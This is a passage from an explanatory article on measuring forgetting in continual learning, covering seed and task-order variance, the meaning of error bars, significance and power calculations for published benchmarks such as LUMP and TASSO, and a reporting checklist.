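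Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. To test this, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After 64 passes through the data, the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, so their advantage was mostly specific to the images in the first half.

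Accuracy on the full test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between these runs. Jordan calculated that it would be 0.145 if each image had its own probability of being misclassified and a network's errors on different images were independent. On an unlimited supply of images, the variance in accuracy would be about a twentieth of the variance on the test set, so the networks' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

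Wang's equation gives the error that the 60,000 runs could not measure because it is the same in every run. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, so the standard error for one run on 10,000 images is 0.23 points. Removing the 0.145 points that vary between runs leaves √(0.23² − 0.145²), or about 0.18 points, which is larger than the variation between runs.

These results may not apply to forgetting. Jordan found much larger real differences between networks when training was short, and when the test images came from a different source than the training images. The second case resembles testing a network on its first task after it has trained on nineteen others.

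### Twenty-four orders of four tasks

Most benchmarks use one task order or a few, and finding out what the others would have given requires running them all. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for motion forecasting, which means predicting where a vehicle or other road user will be a short time later. They used four tasks, which were urban merging, highway merging, intersections and roundabouts, and trained each of four algorithms three times on each of the 24 possible orders, for a total of 288 runs.

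One algorithm had no protection against forgetting. The other three stored up to 2,000 old records. DER (dark experience replay) trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on those records. GSM (gradient scenario memory) and SyReM (synergetic memory rehearsal) restrict weight changes that would raise the error on them.

Li and colleagues measured the distance in metres between the true position and the network's nearest prediction. They also measured the miss rate, which is the share of cases where that distance was too large. The current-task error is the mean error on each task just after the network learns it, and it corresponds to learning accuracy. Because these are errors, positive backward transfer means forgetting and negative means improvement.

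For a given algorithm, the variance of a score splits into two parts:

variance of the score = average variance within an order + variance of the order averages

The first part is the variation between runs that use the same order and differ only in training randomness. Repeating a single order estimates only this part, however many times it is repeated. The second part is how much the expected score varies between orders. Because the experiment includes four algorithms, the split also has a term for the algorithm and one for the interaction, which is how much the effect of the order differs between algorithms. The table gives each term's share of the variation over all 288 runs.

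| Measure | Which task came first | Order of the other tasks | Algorithm | Interaction | Training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-task error, distance | 69.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% | 16.0% |
| Current-task error, miss rate | 58.3% | 6.3% | 1.7% | 10.3% | 23.4% |
| Backward transfer, distance | 75.7% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Backward transfer, miss rate | 89.8% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 4.0% |

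The first two columns add up to the effect of task order, which accounts for 65% to 91% of the variation. Between 90% and 99% of that effect comes from which task was first. The choice of algorithm, which is what a benchmark is meant to compare, accounts for at most 3.4% of the variation.

Nearly all of this comes from one task, urban merging, which had 5,378 records while the others had between 50,905 and 134,269. When urban merging came first, the network had to learn it from random weights, and the error just afterwards averaged 21.5 metres, ranging from 4.7 to 42.9 metres across runs. When the other tasks came first, their errors averaged between 1.0 and 2.8 metres. Urban merging was much easier to learn later in the sequence, with an error of 3.3 metres when it came second and 1.2 metres when it came fourth. By the end of training, the error on it was about one metre regardless of its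 position in the sequence.

Without the six orders that begin with urban merging, the share due to order falls to between 19% and 40%, and training randomness becomes the largest term for three of the four measures. The large percentages therefore reflect this set of tasks more than the effect of task order in general. Urban merging also differed most from the other tasks in vehicle speed, so its size may not fully explain the result. In Split CIFAR-100, every task has the same number of images, so no task would be at a disadvantage because of its size.

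### Why the first task counts for so much

Li and colleagues use a version of backward transfer that averages over all the stages of training, not just the last. After the second task, only the first can have changed, so it has a weight of 1. After the third task, the first two have a weight of 1/2 each, and after the fourth, the first three have 1/3 each. Averaging over the three stages gives the first task a weight of

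(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18

or 61%. The second task has a weight of (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 5/18, and the third has (1/3)/3 = 1/9. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula, each of the three would have 1/3. The imbalance persists in longer sequences: with 20 tasks, the first has a weight of 19% in the stage average, compared with 5% in the standard formula. (The "average forgetting" that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues use is also a stage average and has the same weights.)

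A high initial error on the first task therefore makes later results look like a large improvement. When urban merging came first, stage-averaged backward transfer was −12.2 metres. The standard formula would have given about half that. In those runs, the current-task error averaged 6.25 metres and the final error averaged 1.28 metres. The identity for average accuracy also holds for errors, so standard backward transfer would be (1.28 − 6.25) × 4/3 = −6.6 metres.

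The algorithms' ranking also changes. The table gives distances in metres, and lower is better throughout. The backward transfer columns show averages of the published results for each order.

| Algorithm | First-stage error, urban merging first | Backward transfer, all 24 orders | Backward transfer, other 18 orders | Final error, all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.4 | −3.3 | 0.6 | 1.63 |
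| GSM | 23.6 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.43 |
| SyReM | 18.5 | −2.8 | −0.1 | 1.08 |
| DER | 17.6 | −1.9 | 0.7 | 1.63 |

Over all 24 orders, the network with no protection against forgetting ties with GSM for the best backward transfer. These two also performed worst at first on urban merging, so they had the most room to improve. SyReM has the best backward transfer in the other 18 orders and the lowest final error overall. Li and colleagues redrew the three runs at random for each algorithm and order 5,000 times, and SyReM had the lowest final error every time.

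An apparent effect of order can also be training randomness in disguise. Two of the orders start with urban merging and then highway merging, and differ only in whether intersections or roundabouts come last. They rank the four algorithms by current-task distance in exactly opposite ways:

| Last two tasks | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, roundabouts | GSM (6.1) | DER (6.2) | SyReM (7.2) | No protection (8.3) |
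| Roundabouts, intersections | No protection (5.0) | SyReM (6.6) | DER (6.7) | GSM (8.0) |

Most of the differences between the two orders arose on urban merging, before the orders diverged, when the networks in both were doing exactly the same thing. They are therefore not good evidence that GSM does badly on roundabouts. The error can be anywhere from 5 to 43 metres, so three runs were too few to average out the random variation.

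### Does order matter when the tasks are similar in size?

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, compared the effect of changing the task order with that of changing the random seed. Each task was to sort striped patterns into two classes. They made 14 sets of six tasks and trained three networks on each set: a baseline, one with the same order but a new seed, and one with a new order and a new seed. A new seed alone changed the forgetting score by an average of 0.005. Changing the order as well changed the score significantly more.

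A simpler experiment with three tasks compared two orders that differed only in that the last two tasks were swapped. One order had 0.11 more forgetting and 0.06 lower average accuracy than the other. The networks were small, and all the tasks shared a single output.

Bell and Lawrence also looked for good and bad task orders. They estimated how sharply the error on one task would rise as the network began to learn another, and found the orders with the largest and smallest totals of these estimates. The orders with the largest totals led to less forgetting on every dataset, though they had expected the opposite. For a ResNet on five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.105 in their table but 0.011 in their text. The table is probably right, because its comparisons with a random order, 0.063 and 0.043, add up to 0.106.

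On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, the difference was only 0.035. They take this as a sign that order matters less in longer sequences, though the two experiments also used different images. The best-looking order was significantly better than a random one on only one of the four datasets, so their method is more useful as evidence that order matters than as a way to choose an order.

Lai and colleagues studied six classes split into three tasks of two. There are 15 ways to pair the classes and six ways to order each set of pairs, which gives 90 class sequences. With Hide-Prompt, a method for pretrained networks, accuracy on classes from CIFAR-100 differed by up to 20 points between the easiest and hardest sequences. Most methods did better when similar classes, such as apples and pears, were in different tasks. The 20-point difference therefore reflects both which classes the network learns together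 and when it learns them. With 100 classes in ten tasks, there are about 10⁹² sequences, which is too many to test them all.

### Some methods are more sensitive to order than others

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (*MedCL-Bench*, 2026) trained the language model T5-base on ten biomedical text datasets in eight random orders. The tasks included answering questions about research papers and detecting interactions between drugs. They capped each training set at 1,000 examples, so the tasks were closer in size than Li and colleagues' tasks. The standard deviations below are calculated from the published average accuracies for each order.

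| Method | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 19.4% | 36.2% | 6.7 points |
| L2 (penalises any change to the weights) | 51.9% | 69.9% | 5.8 points |
| Replay of stored examples | 58.1% | 63.6% | 2.2 points |
| GEM (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method) | 66.8% | 73.7% | 2.0 points |
| Adapters (small added modules, original weights frozen) | 72.0% | 73.3% | 0.4 points |
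| All tasks at once | 75.2% | 77.0% | 0.5 points |

A comparison of L2 and replay on a single order could have favoured either method. Replay was ahead by about one point on average over the eight orders, but it was ahead by 7.8 points on the fourth, and L2 was ahead by 9.0 points on the eighth.

Zeng and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the same task order, so their spreads mix the effect of order with ordinary training randomness. We can roughly separate the two using the last row. A network that trains on all the tasks at once has no task order, so its standard deviation of 0.5 points presumably comes from training randomness alone. Sequential training may be noisier, but probably not by enough to explain a spread of 6.7 points. The adapters varied no more than joint training did, which makes sense because they leave the original weights unchanged.

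All eight orders used the same test sets, with at most 500 items each, so none of these spreads includes the test sets' sampling error. For an average accuracy of about 72% over ten tasks, that error is roughly 0.6 points, which is larger than the adapters' standard deviation.

*Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) compares methods on 50 random task sequences in each of several domains. Again, the results of some methods varied much more than those of others.

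### Evaluation noise in language models

An image classifier with frozen weights normally gives the same image the same label every time. Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. This is evaluation noise, and it occurs even without retraining.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed used to generate the answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeats, with the most variation on two competition tests with only 30 and 40 problems. The 15-point figure may be a range rather than a standard deviation, because if a model answers 30 problems independently, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points.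 One more correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

A forgetting score for a language model is the difference between two noisy measurements, so evaluation noise can make an unchanged model appear to have forgotten. Generating several answers to each question reduces this noise without training another model, which reducing training noise would require. Wang found this worthwhile because, in comparisons between two models on the same questions, prediction noise (variation between answers to the same question) was typically larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions).

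### Training noise in language models

Measuring training noise requires retraining the model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The model always chose its most probable next word, so there was no deliberate randomness in its answers. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. That range was larger than every difference between training recipes that they had been trying to explain.

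They report a sampling error of ±3.4 points for their 1,000-question test. If this is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, well below the 4.4-point standard deviation between runs. So training noise was larger than sampling error here, whereas it was smaller in Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs. The second model scored low partly because it left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Other properties hardly changed between runs, and all three models reasoned in Greek at similar length.

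Training a language model from scratch is too expensive to repeat often, but several groups have done it with smaller models:

- *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly very consistent, but a few runs were clear outliers.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the training data came in the same order and only the initial weights changed.
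- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares two ways of training a model of 3 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The large gains appeared with every seed, but a small effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

Fixing one source of randomness reduces the variation between runs less than one might expect. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed. If the two effects added, changing both would give √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105, but the measured value was 0.0082. Each estimate comes from only five models, but Bouthillier and colleagues also found that the sources do not add up. This is probably because training amplifies any small difference. Jordan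 confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between networks as a new seed, though this depended on the length of training.

Runs can disagree in this way even when their scores are similar. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of a language model fine-tuned with two seeds, where both versions were 60% accurate but only 20% of their predictions overlapped. Item-by-item counts of forgetting, like those of Harmon and colleagues, may therefore include changes that a new seed alone could have caused.

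## What can be concluded from three runs, and what should be reported?

A score such as "82.30 ± 1.35" summarises a few runs that could easily have come out differently. To judge whether one method beats another, readers need to know how far the mean of those runs may lie from the mean of all possible runs. With only three runs, that distance can be large, and the number after the "±" often understates it.

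### What does the "±" mean?

Suppose three runs of one method reach accuracies of 78%, 80% and 82%. The mean is 80. The sample standard deviation, s, describes how much individual runs differ:

s = √{[(78 − 80)² + (80 − 80)² + (82 − 80)²] / (3 − 1)} = 2

The standard error, s/√n for n runs, describes how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the three-run experiment many times. Here it is 2/√3 ≈ 1.15.

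A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that catches the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. Its formula is

mean ± t × s/√n

where t depends on the number of runs. It is 4.30 for three runs and approaches 1.96 for very many, so the interval here is 80 ± 5.0. Papers print all of these quantities after a "±", and some use 1.96 even for small samples.

| What the "±" stands for | Value for 78, 80 and 82 |
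|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.15 |
| Standard deviation, dividing by n | 1.63 |
| Standard deviation, dividing by n − 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 2.26 |
| 95% confidence interval, with the right t | 4.97 |

Dividing by n makes the standard deviation too small, because the runs lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With three runs, the result is 18% lower than with n − 1. This mistake is easy to make because dividing by n is the default in NumPy, a widely used software library.

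Three runs also reveal little about the spread itself. The table gives 95% intervals in multiples of s.

| Runs | Interval for the true mean | Interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48s | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 5 | ± 1.24s | 0.60s to 2.9s |
| 10 | ± 0.72s | 0.69s to 1.8s |
| 20 | ± 0.47s | 0.76s to 1.5s |

With three runs, the sample standard deviation s is smaller than the true standard deviation 63% of the time. A very small "±" from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method's results vary little between runs.

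These figures assume that the runs are independent and that their scores are normally distributed. Three runs are too few to check for normality, and the scores of a method that occasionally fails badly are not normally distributed.

### Did LUMP beat synaptic intelligence?

Madaan and colleagues report that LUMP, their method of blending old images into new ones, had 15% less forgetting than synaptic intelligence (SI) on Split CIFAR-100 and 57.1% less on Split Tiny-ImageNet. SI penalises changes to the weights that did most to reduce the error on earlier tasks.

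Their results table gives means and standard deviations over three runs but no significance tests. The tests below are new calculations from those published figures, for networks trained with SimSiam. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads:

t = (mean A − mean B) / √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods had the same true mean. A positive advantage means LUMP did better.

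| Score | LUMP | SI | LUMP's advantage in points (95% interval) | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 91.00 ± 0.40 | 92.75 ± 0.06 | −1.8 (−2.7 to −0.8) | −7.5 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 forgetting | 2.92 ± 0.53 | 1.81 ± 0.21 | −1.1 (−2.3 to 0.0) | −3.4 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 82.30 ± 1.35 | 80.08 ± 1.30 | 2.2 (−0.8 to 5.2) | 2.05 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 forgetting | 4.71 ± 1.52 | 5.54 ± 1.30 | 0.8 (−2.4 to 4.1) | 0.72 | 0.51 |
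| Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | 76.66 ± 2.39 | 72.34 ± 0.42 | 4.3 (−1.4 to 10.0) | 3.1 | 0.09 |
| Tiny-ImageNet forgetting | 3.54 ± 1.04 | 8.26 ± 0.64 | 4.7 (2.6 to 6.8) | 6.7 | 0.005 |

The 15% reduction in forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 is well within the noise. Relative to SI's 5.54 points, the interval runs from 43% more forgetting to 73% less. The results do support a reduction on Split Tiny-ImageNet, though its true size could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

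Running six tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.008. Only the Tiny-ImageNet forgetting result is below this threshold. If the published standard deviations were calculated by dividing by n instead of n − 1, that result's p-value would rise to about 0.01 and narrowly miss the threshold.

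A high p-value doesn't show that two methods are equal. The same table from Madaan and colleagues repeats the comparison with Barlow Twins, and there LUMP's forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 is 3.53 ± 0.83 against 7.43 ± 0.67 for SI. That gives a p-value of about 0.004. LUMP may well forget less than SI on this dataset, then, even though the three SimSiam runs couldn't show it. (Both methods used settings carried over from SimSiam in that experiment, which may have hurt SI more.)

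Checking whether error bars overlap cannot replace a statistical test. With three runs per method and equal spreads, error bars that just fail to overlap correspond to a p-value of 0.07 if they extend one standard deviation either side of the mean, and 0.23 if they extend one standard error.

### Why is forgetting harder to measure than accuracy?

A forgetting score is a difference between two noisy accuracies. If both have standard deviation s and correlation ρ across runs, their difference has standard deviation

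s × √[2(1 − ρ)]

which equals s when ρ is 0.5. So forgetting is often about as noisy as accuracy in percentage points, but it is a much smaller number. LUMP's standard deviation on Split CIFAR-100 is 1.6% of its accuracy and 32% of its forgetting score.

Sun, Barbato and colleagues (2026), in *TASSO*, provide an unusually clear example. Their method trains CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image datasets in turn. Their forgetting score subtracts the worst later accuracy on each task from the accuracy just after learning it. They ran one task order with seven seeds:

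| Seed | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 85.73 | 0.89 |
| 123 | 86.03 | 0.65 |
| 1234 | 85.62 | 0.73 |
| 12345 | 85.39 | 1.21 |
| 123456 | 85.79 | 0.61 |
| 1234567 | 85.87 | 0.63 |
| 1102 | 85.74 | 0.81 |
| Mean ± published standard deviation | 85.74 ± 0.19 | 0.79 ± 0.20 |

The two standard deviations are almost the same, but 0.20 is a quarter of the forgetting score and a tiny fraction of the accuracy. The highest forgetting score is twice the lowest. (The published values match division by n. Dividing by n − 1 gives 0.20 for accuracy and 0.21 for forgetting.)

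Seeds 123, 123456 and 1234567 alone would have given a forgetting score of 0.63 ± 0.02, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.68 that excludes the seven-seed mean of 0.79. Seeds 42, 12345 and 1102 would have given 0.97 ± 0.21. Of the 35 possible sets of three seeds, 20 leave out the worst run, which scored 1.21.

The seed table also helps interpret the paper's other results, most of which come from a single seed. If s is known from repeated runs, two single-run scores must differ by about t × s × √2 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses this formula for repeated evaluations of one fixed model. For forgetting in TASSO, it gives 2.45 × 0.21 × √2, or 0.73 points, assuming the compared versions vary about as much.

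Sun and colleagues report that adding one component of their method lowered forgetting from 1.00 to 0.81, "about 20% better". That gap of 0.19 is smaller than one standard deviation between seeds. They also say their chosen size for another component is best on all three of their measures, with forgetting of 0.81 against 0.85 for sizes half and twice as large. Neither comparison is evidence of reduced forgetting. The comparison with their closest competitor, SnD, is stronger evidence. SnD scored 1.70 on the same order with the same seed, a gap of 0.89.

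### How many runs are enough?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs needed for a given power when comparing reinforcement learning methods. They also warn that the test's error rates become inaccurate when the data violate its assumptions. The same calculation applies to forgetting scores. The table gives the number of runs needed for 80% power with a two-sided t-test at the 5% level, assuming both methods have the same standard deviation.

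| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |

With three runs per method, a true difference of one standard deviation produces a significant result about one time in six. The difference has to be about 3.1 standard deviations to reach 80% power. Confirming the 0.19-point improvement in TASSO's forgetting would take roughly 20 seeds for each version.

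The same difficulty arises in out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising images that belong to none of the trained classes. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counted how many simulated experiments Welch's test needed to separate two methods. Five or fewer were enough in only six cases, and in several set-ups 1,000 were not enough.

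Experimenters can often use fewer runs if they pair them. They train both methods under the same conditions, subtract one score from the other within each pair, and analyse the differences. The subtraction cancels out anything that makes a task order hard for both methods. Detecting a true difference of one standard deviation with 80% power takes 18 pairs if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated, nine if the correlation is 0.6, and four if it is 0.9.

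The forgetting scores that Sun and colleagues publish for eight task orders show the effect:

| Task order | SnD | TASSO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1.79 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

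The scores correlate at about 0.6 across orders, so pairing halves the variance of the difference and narrows its 95% interval from 0.18–0.88 to 0.26–0.80. The interval is approximate because the eight orders are rotations of a single list rather than independent draws from all possible orders.

Pairing by task order doesn't always help. In the biomedical benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, the difference in accuracy between GEM and small added adapters has a variance of 4.7 across orders, which is higher than the 4.1 obtained by adding the two methods' separate variances. The adapters' accuracy hardly depended on the order, so there was little shared variation to remove.

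Using the same seeds for both methods may help less than using the same orders, because training amplifies small differences between the methods. Sharing seeds takes no extra work, though, and it matters more if the seed also determines the class split.

### Picking the winner

Many results tables print the best mean in bold, regardless of its uncertainty. Madaan and colleagues do this and also underline the second-best result. Li and colleagues trained four traffic-forecasting algorithms on all 24 orders of four tasks, and they use bold only when the gap between the best two results exceeds the pooled standard deviation of their runs. The gap was that large in 2 to 11 of the 24 orders for current-task error and backward transfer, and in 16 or 17 for final error.

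Even their rule is lenient, because with three runs per method, a gap of exactly one standard deviation corresponds to a p-value of 0.29. The rule removes the most misleading bold type but doesn't establish that one method is better than another.

The more methods a table compares, the more its best score is likely to overstate that method's true performance. If ten methods were equally good, the best of their three-run means would be, on average, about 0.9 single-run standard deviations above their true mean. If a paper made 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one difference with p below 0.05.

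Chanin found that the winning method can easily change with the random seed. He studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a longer list of mostly inactive features, training four variants with three seeds each and scoring them on 34 measures. On nine measures, each seed produced a different winner. If the variants were equally good, this would happen by chance 37.5% of the time, so these winners are almost no evidence of which variant is better. He could confidently distinguish differences between variants from chance on only seven measures, four of which measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its input.

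Selecting runs after seeing the results is even worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) criticised reinforcement learning papers that reported only the best few of their runs. Reporting the best three of ten raises the mean by about 1.1 standard deviations and makes the method's results look more consistent than they are.

Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some split will often look significant. But a researcher who compared five runs of an old method with five of a "new" one that changed nothing could get such a split by chance.

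### Tuning on the sequence that gives the score

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty on weight changes. Researchers commonly train on the whole task sequence with many settings, keep the best, and report its score on the same sequence. *Three scenarios for continual learning* pointed out in 2019 that such a search uses data from all the tasks, whereas a continual learner is supposed to see each task once and in order. The paper still used the search, to give the methods it compared the best possible chance.

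Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested how much this practice inflates methods' results. They tried 30 random combinations of settings per method, each on five class orders, and chose the best. They then applied those settings to different classes, with the same numbers of tasks and classes per task, and measured accuracy over five orders. The study took more than 8,000 experiments.

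On the data used for tuning, newer methods generally beat older ones, as their papers had claimed. On a new set of 100 ImageNet classes, two recent methods, FOSTER and MEMO, did worse than several older ones, and a third, BEEF, failed to train with certain seeds. DER held up best. DER here means dynamically expandable representation, a network that grows with each task, not dark experience replay. Methods for pretrained networks showed a similar pattern, with some of the newest losing their advantage on new data.

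Part of the decline may come from settings that suit one dataset and not another, rather than from luck in the search. But luck alone can have a substantial effect. If all 30 combinations were equally good, the best five-order mean would still be about 0.9 standard deviations too high. More runs with the selected settings on the same sequence would reduce the noise in the final score, but they wouldn't show whether the settings work on another sequence.

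When some runs fail, as BEEF's did, the mean over the finished runs shows only how the method performs when it works, so papers should also report how many runs failed.

### How many runs do papers report?

Recent papers differ in how many runs they use and how they analyse them. *Modulating Merging Strengths via Joint Loss Estimation for LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) uses three seeds for most experiments and one for an additional analysis. *Contrastive Consolidation of Top-Down Modulations Achieves Sparsely Supervised Continual Learning* (2025) uses four. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) uses five and adds paired t-tests. *KuaiRecV2* (2026), a benchmark for recommendation systems, gives no significance analysis and reports only that repeated runs were consistent. These four examples don't establish what is typical.

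All four papers include answers to a standard conference questionnaire about statistical significance. Under its guidelines, authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, such as the initial weights or how the data were divided. An answer like "three random seeds" does not identify those sources.

*LibContinual* (2025), a software library, re-ran 19 published methods with five seeds each. For most methods, accuracy was within two percentage points of the originally reported figure, and the paper attributes some of the remaining variation to original experiments that hadn't used several seeds. A lead of one or two points over a number copied from another paper is therefore hard to interpret, since a different implementation could produce it.

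*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) covers 415 papers that address randomness in training or prompting models with few labels. Of these, 254 only acknowledge the problem, typically by reporting one value aggregated over several runs. The other 161 investigate the randomness or try to reduce it. The survey selected papers that mention the problem, so its proportions probably overstate how careful the field is.

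### When are a few runs enough?

Three runs can be enough to show a difference between methods if the effect is large. In the experiments by Madaan and colleagues, ordinary supervised training on Split CIFAR-100 had a forgetting score of 31.23 ± 0.41, compared with 10.19 ± 0.37 for SimSiam. The 21-point difference is 66 times its standard error. More seeds would add almost nothing, and the doubts about this comparison concern its design.

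Even one run can be informative if the difference is large. To save computation, Zeng and colleagues tested larger language models on only one of their eight task orders. GEM's accuracy fell from 68.8% on T5-base to 38.2% on Qwen-0.6B. Its standard deviation across orders on T5-base was 2.0 points, so a three-point drop would have meant little, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance unless GEM's accuracy varies far more across orders on Qwen-0.6B.

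Computing time limits how often experiments on large models can be repeated. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, replay-based methods took roughly four to nine times as much computing time as plain sequential training. But many standard experiments need much less. One run of TASSO takes 96 minutes on a single consumer graphics card and one run of SnD takes 110, so 17 runs of each would take about 58 hours in total.

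If the budget allows only a few runs, spreading them over task orders usually helps more than repeating one order. For K randomly chosen orders with R runs each,

variance of the mean = (variance between orders)/K + (variance from training)/(K × R)

Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of two points between orders and one point between training runs on the same order. Eight runs on one order then leave a standard error of 2.0 points for the average over all orders. One run on each of eight orders reduces it to 0.8. Two runs on each of four orders give 1.1, but they also let the experimenter estimate how much variation comes from training alone.

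Lai and colleagues argue that several random task orders are not enough, because a small sample rarely contains the easiest and hardest ones. They use the similarity between tasks to search for these extreme orders and include them in the evaluation, which helps show how badly a method can do. A random sample is simpler for estimating average performance, because its mean is correct on average and its uncertainty is easy to calculate.

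### Resampling and sign-flip tests

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs with replacement and recalculating the mean each time. Henderson and colleagues recommended it in 2017, along with a bootstrap power analysis, which multiplies the scores by a factor such as 1.25 and checks how often the resampled data show a significant improvement. If they seldom do, the experiment needs more runs.

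The bootstrap is unreliable with three runs. No resampled mean can fall outside the range of the three observed values, and the true median lies outside that range 25% of the time. A nominal 95% bootstrap interval therefore contains the true median at most 75% of the time.

Li and colleagues avoid much of this problem by averaging each algorithm's score over 72 resampled runs, three for each of the 24 orders. The spread within each set of three is still about 18% too small, but the errors partly average out across sets.

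The sign-flip test is an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If two methods are equally good, each paired difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how often the mean difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. TASSO forgot less than SnD on all eight orders, so only two of the 256 combinations count: the observed one and the one with every sign reversed. The p-value is therefore 2/256, or about 0.008.

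With three pairs there are only eight possible combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25, however large the difference. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six pairs. The t-test can reach significance with three runs only because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed.

Zeng and colleagues apply sign-flip tests to their eight orders and correct for multiple comparisons with Holm's method. They find that the adapters beat replay but L2, which penalises any change to the weights, does not. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Eight orders can't give a p-value below about 0.008, so no result can pass with more than six tests. Researchers who plan many comparisons need to run more orders or choose a short list of comparisons in advance.

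Publishing the accuracy matrix for every run would let readers do most of these analyses themselves. They can't pair the runs or identify a failed one from a mean and a standard deviation alone. Li and colleagues release their results for each run, and Zeng and colleagues print the scores for each order.

### A checklist for reporting

- State the number of runs, including any that failed, and what changed between them: initial weights, class split, task order, stored examples or test images.
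- Say what "±" means, and divide by n − 1 when estimating a standard deviation.
- Publish the accuracy matrix for every run.
- Fix the task orders in advance and use the same ones for every method.
- Give an interval for the difference between methods, paired where possible, in percentage points as well as percentages.
- Choose settings on a separate task sequence, with the same search effort for every method.
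- State how many comparisons were made, and don't mark a winner that the runs can't separate from the runner-up.
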